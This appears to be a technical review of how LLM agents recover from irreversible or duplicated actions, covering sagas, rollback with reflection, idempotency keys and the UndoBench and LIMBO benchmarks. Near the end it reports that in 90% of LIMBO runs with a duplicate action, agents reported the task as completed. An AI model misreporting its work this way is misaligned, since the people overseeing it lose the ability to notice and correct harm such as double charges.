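*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to teams of language-model agents. In its main example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the flight home is unavailable, the system cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight. The traveler may still owe cancellation fees, so the result is acceptable but not identical to the starting point.

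Sagas therefore suit compensable actions as well as reversible ones. They can't help with a step that has no compensating action, which is another reason to put such a step last. While a saga is running, other people can see and react to its unfinished results. If the agent holds the last hotel room for an hour and then cancels, someone else may have booked a different hotel by then. A cancellation can also fail, and then the system has to keep trying or ask a person.

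SagaLLM stores the details needed for a cancellation outside the model's context, so that they aren't lost in a long conversation. These details include confirmation numbers, deadlines and the links between bookings. Chang and Geng tested the system on four planning problems. In one, a delayed flight forces a family to reschedule Thanksgiving dinner. Claude 3.7 on its own produced a schedule that left the oven unattended with the turkey inside and served dinner half an hour late. Such problems test whether a system remembers its constraints when plans change. They are a weak test of compensation, because the system only cancels entries in a schedule, not bookings with a company.

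Kang and colleagues included a simplified saga method in their customer-service tests of POLAR. The method raised the average reward in only 7 of 18 combinations of model and company, and lowered it in all six that involved the two strongest models. They adapted the method from SagaLLM without checking that it reproduced the original, so these results are weak evidence against SagaLLM itself.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to repairing failures in cloud computing systems. Separate agents detect a problem, diagnose it and try to fix it. According to Kang and colleagues, an undo agent keeps a stack of actions so it can reverse the most recent one first. The system groups actions into short transactions and keeps or undoes each group based on a measure of how severe the problem is. A failed repair should then leave the system no worse than before, and the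 agents can try something else.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, reports that STRATUS fixed problems at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. That ratio compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from undoing. Cloud operations are also a favorable case for undoing, because operators already monitor their systems closely and can measure whether a repair made things worse, while few offices have a comparable measure for a badly worded contract.

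### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rolls back the agent's memory and files together. The system saves the context and the project folder each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list and writes a short note about what it tried and why that failed. The system restores the context and files to that checkpoint, adds the note to the context and lets the agent continue.

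They tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. After each submission, the agent learns only which requirement it failed first. A run ends when the agent meets all the requirements or fails the same one five times in a row.

With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the success rate on MettleBench from 62.2% to 87.8%, and it helped most on tasks that normally required long runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Starting over with notes from earlier attempts scored 70.8% there. The smaller gain may be a better guide to ordinary work, since MettleBench tasks often include operations that standard tools can't reverse.

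One MettleBench task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalog a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. In each of three runs with different strategies, the agent had trouble with the catalog:

- An agent that could only go forward used a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It later made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals.
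- An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back each time but lost its repairs to the library. It failed 26 times.
- An agent with AgentRewind made the same wrong choice of setting, returned to the moment just before it, and kept both the repairs and the original files. It met all ten requirements.

### Keeping the lesson

Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of AgentRewind one at a time.

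| Version | Success on MettleBench |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Rewinding without the note was worse than not rewinding, probably because an exact restoration gives the model the same input as before. If it had a 70% chance of choosing the wrong setting the first time, it has a 70% chance the second time. An agent that carries on without rewinding still has its failure in the context. Restoring the context without the files was worse still, presumably because the agent's memory no longer matched the folder it was working in.

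The note can also cause errors if it includes facts that the rollback made false. Suppose an agent takes a key from a drawer, finds that it doesn't open the cabinet, and rolls back to before it took the key. "This key doesn't open the cabinet" is still true, but "I have the key" is now false.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this distinction, called Rollback-Induced Reflection. Its memory holds the goal, facts about how the environment works, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which the agent must get from the restored checkpoint.

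The method also relies less on the agent to notice that it is stuck. A reviewer, which uses the same model as the agent, examines the run when the agent asks for a rollback or after a set number of steps. By default that number is between 4 and 8, and it is lower if the previous review found cause for concern. If the reviewer chooses a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint without the obstacle, to keep as much progress as possible.

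Yu and colleagues tested their method with three models on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and the GAIA questions. Averaged over the three benchmarks, its success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than that of the best of five other methods, depending on the model. The one exception among the nine combinations of model and benchmark was GAIA with the strongest model, where a method that only keeps notes did 2 points better.

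On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, a standard agent succeeded on 67.9% of tasks. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4%, reflection alone to 70.5%, and the two together to 76.8%. The combined gain of 8.9 points is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. This fits the results from AgentRewind. Reflection helps less if the agent still has to deal with the effects of its mistakes, and rollback helps less if the agent has learned nothing from them.

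### A payment whose reply never arrives

Neither rollback nor a saga can start until the agent knows which actions took effect, and sometimes it doesn't. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The agent sends the request and the payment service charges the card, but the network loses the reply. The agent sees only that the request timed out. Engineers call this a *lost acknowledgment*.

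The agent can't tell from the timeout whether its request reached the payment service. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice, but if it gives up, the subscription may lapse.

An *idempotency key* removes the dilemma. It is a label, such as "renewal-99-december", that the agent or its harness attaches to the request before first sending it and reuses on every retry.

| Event | Without a key | With a key |
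|---|---|---|
| The first request arrives | The service charges $1,200 | The service charges $1,200 and stores the key with the receipt |
| The network loses the reply | The agent sees a timeout | The agent sees a timeout |
| The agent tries again | The service charges another $1,200 | The service finds the key and returns the first receipt |
| Total charged | $2,400 | $1,200 |

If the first request never arrived, the service has no record of the key and processes the retry as a new request. The agent can therefore retry safely without knowing what happened.

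The service has to store the key and make the charge in a single transaction, as *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) specifies for its own design. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps can leave a charge without a stored key. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes this kind of gap in software that logs agents' tool calls. The software completes the key's record in a separate transaction, so, judging from the code, a badly timed crash followed by a retry would log one call twice.

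Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary program retries by resending the same request, but a language model writes the request again and may word it differently. If the harness computes the key from the text of the request, changing "Dec. renewal" to "December renewal" produces a new key and a second charge. Two separate actions can also get the same key. Sah and colleagues compute keys from the task and the details of the call, so if a user wanted two identical payments in one task, the service would make only one. It is safer for the harness to assign one key to each intended action and keep it for all retries.

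An idempotency key can prevent any class of action from being repeated, including an irreversible one like sending an email. It doesn't undo the action, so it doesn't help if the first request was wrong.

### UndoBench

Sah and colleagues measured how agents cope with lost acknowledgments, using twelve tasks in simulated business software. They ran each task in pairs of runs with the same random seed. One run was normal, and in the other an action took effect but the agent never received the reply. A run succeeded only if it reached its goal without duplicating anything.

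Across 2,880 pairs of runs, one normal and one with a fault, agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the run with a fault succeeded only 46.7% of the time. The pairing rules out the explanation that the agents couldn't do the tasks.

These figures combine three recovery methods. Naive retry, in which the harness repeats a failed call up to three times, recovered in 42.8% of cases and caused duplicate effects in 53.3% of all trials. Adding idempotency keys raised recovery only to 53.5%, because three of the twelve tasks used services that supported keys. Recovery was 100% in those three tasks. Keeping a local log of the agent's actions gave 43.9% recovery, hardly better than naive retry, because the log couldn't show whether the service had acted.

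The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Sah and colleagues then repeated it with two commercial models.

| Models | Success without a fault | Recovery with naive retry | Trials with duplicates, naive retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 51.3% |

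These results don't establish that the commercial models are worse at recovering. With only twelve tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recovery rate runs from 3% to 44%. The harness also retries automatically, so the model has little opportunity to use its judgment. When Sah and colleagues gave all twelve tasks services that supported keys, the commercial models recovered in 97.2% of cases and caused no duplicates.

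Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. With the commercial models, naive retry recovered in 78.4% of cases if the fault came before the action took effect and 21.5% if it came after. The faults that were hardest to recover from interrupted an action that had several parts. On the four tasks where this was possible, naive retry, keys and the local log all recovered in 0% of cases, while checking the state of the service before retrying recovered in 26%. In one task, an interrupted Git operation left a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to repair it.

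### LIMBO

Whoever builds the harness decides whether it retries actions automatically. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested what happens when the model decides whether to retry. Li's benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and records every effect. Li instructed the models to make sure each action happened exactly once. The table shows how often six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action.

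| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action took effect, but the reply never arrived | 0.5% |
| The action took effect, but the service reported an error | 8% |
| The request timed out and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered a successful request twice | 74% |

The 0.5% is for the same kind of fault that produced duplicates in most of Gemini's trials in UndoBench. The frontier models avoided duplicates by checking whether the action had taken effect before retrying. When Li added automatic retries below the model, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the duplicate happened before the model saw any error. This probably explains most of the difference between the two benchmarks.

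Checking whether an action took effect fails when the request is still on its way. The agent finds nothing and tries again, and then both requests take effect. This happened in 25% of runs with a delayed request for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees only a success and has nothing to check, so all six models had nearly the same rate of duplicate actions.

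Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of delayed requests. If the network loses a request, an agent that always finishes its task must eventually send it again, say within ten minutes. If the original request is instead merely slow and takes effect after eleven minutes, the agent can't tell the difference during the first ten, so it sends the request again and the action happens twice. Waiting longer doesn't prevent this unless the service guarantees a maximum delay, because the original request could take longer still.

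Waiting worked well when delays were short and predictable. If every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting up to an hour before checking gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. With keys on every service, agents got the right result in 92% of runs and took about one minute.

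Overall, offering keys everywhere cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents attached them in 98% of runs with a fault. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

Surprisingly, frontier models duplicated fewer actions on services that gave them no way to check whether a request had gone through (13%) than on services where they could check (about 30%). When they couldn't check, they asked a human operator in 87% of runs. A check that can't detect a delayed request may therefore be worse than no check, because agents trust it. Similarly, when Li added a safety layer described as verifying actions before repeating them, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often, and its duplicates after delayed requests rose from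 50% to 71%.

### Does good infrastructure make irreversibility a minor problem?

The results for idempotency keys and rollback give some support to the view that irreversibility is mostly an engineering problem. Rollback works well for file edits, which make up much of what agents do, and keys can nearly eliminate duplicate payments. An operator who controls all the software an agent touches could probably keep most of its mistakes from doing much harm.

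Most operators don't control every system their agents act on. In LIMBO, only two of the eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat accept an idempotency key, and Li thinks many real services offer even less support. Sah and colleagues left snapshots and sagas out of their comparison partly because they couldn't take a snapshot of a remote payment service and had no compensating actions to call. AgentRewind restores only the project folder. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) proposes a central service that records every approved action and returns the stored result when an agent requests the same action again, but it doesn't guarantee that outside systems will ignore repeated requests.

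Rollback can also lead an agent to repeat a payment it no longer has a record of, and Wang and colleagues note that current frameworks allow this. AgentRewind avoids part of the problem by copying the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of rerunning them, but the agent may still resend an email it sent after the checkpoint. After a rollback, the agent therefore needs to remember the emails it sent, even though it should forget the file edits that were undone. A harness can handle this by keeping a list of external effects that rollbacks don't change.

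The hardest limit to overcome is that someone has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone, and agents often miss their own errors. In MettleBench, a program told the agent after every submission that something was wrong, but real tasks rarely provide such feedback. In 90% of the LIMBO runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to ask for a refund.

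Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions, 90% of the actions have a working undo, and someone notices 60% of the 100 in time. If noticing an action is independent of having an undo for it, the system repairs 54 and leaves 46. Extending undo to every action would still leave 40. Raising the share noticed to 90% instead would leave 19.

Some systems delay an action so that it can still be cancelled. An email program might hold each message for 30 seconds before sending it. That is long enough for a person who spots a wrong address just after clicking "send", but probably not for someone who reviews an agent's work at the end of the day.
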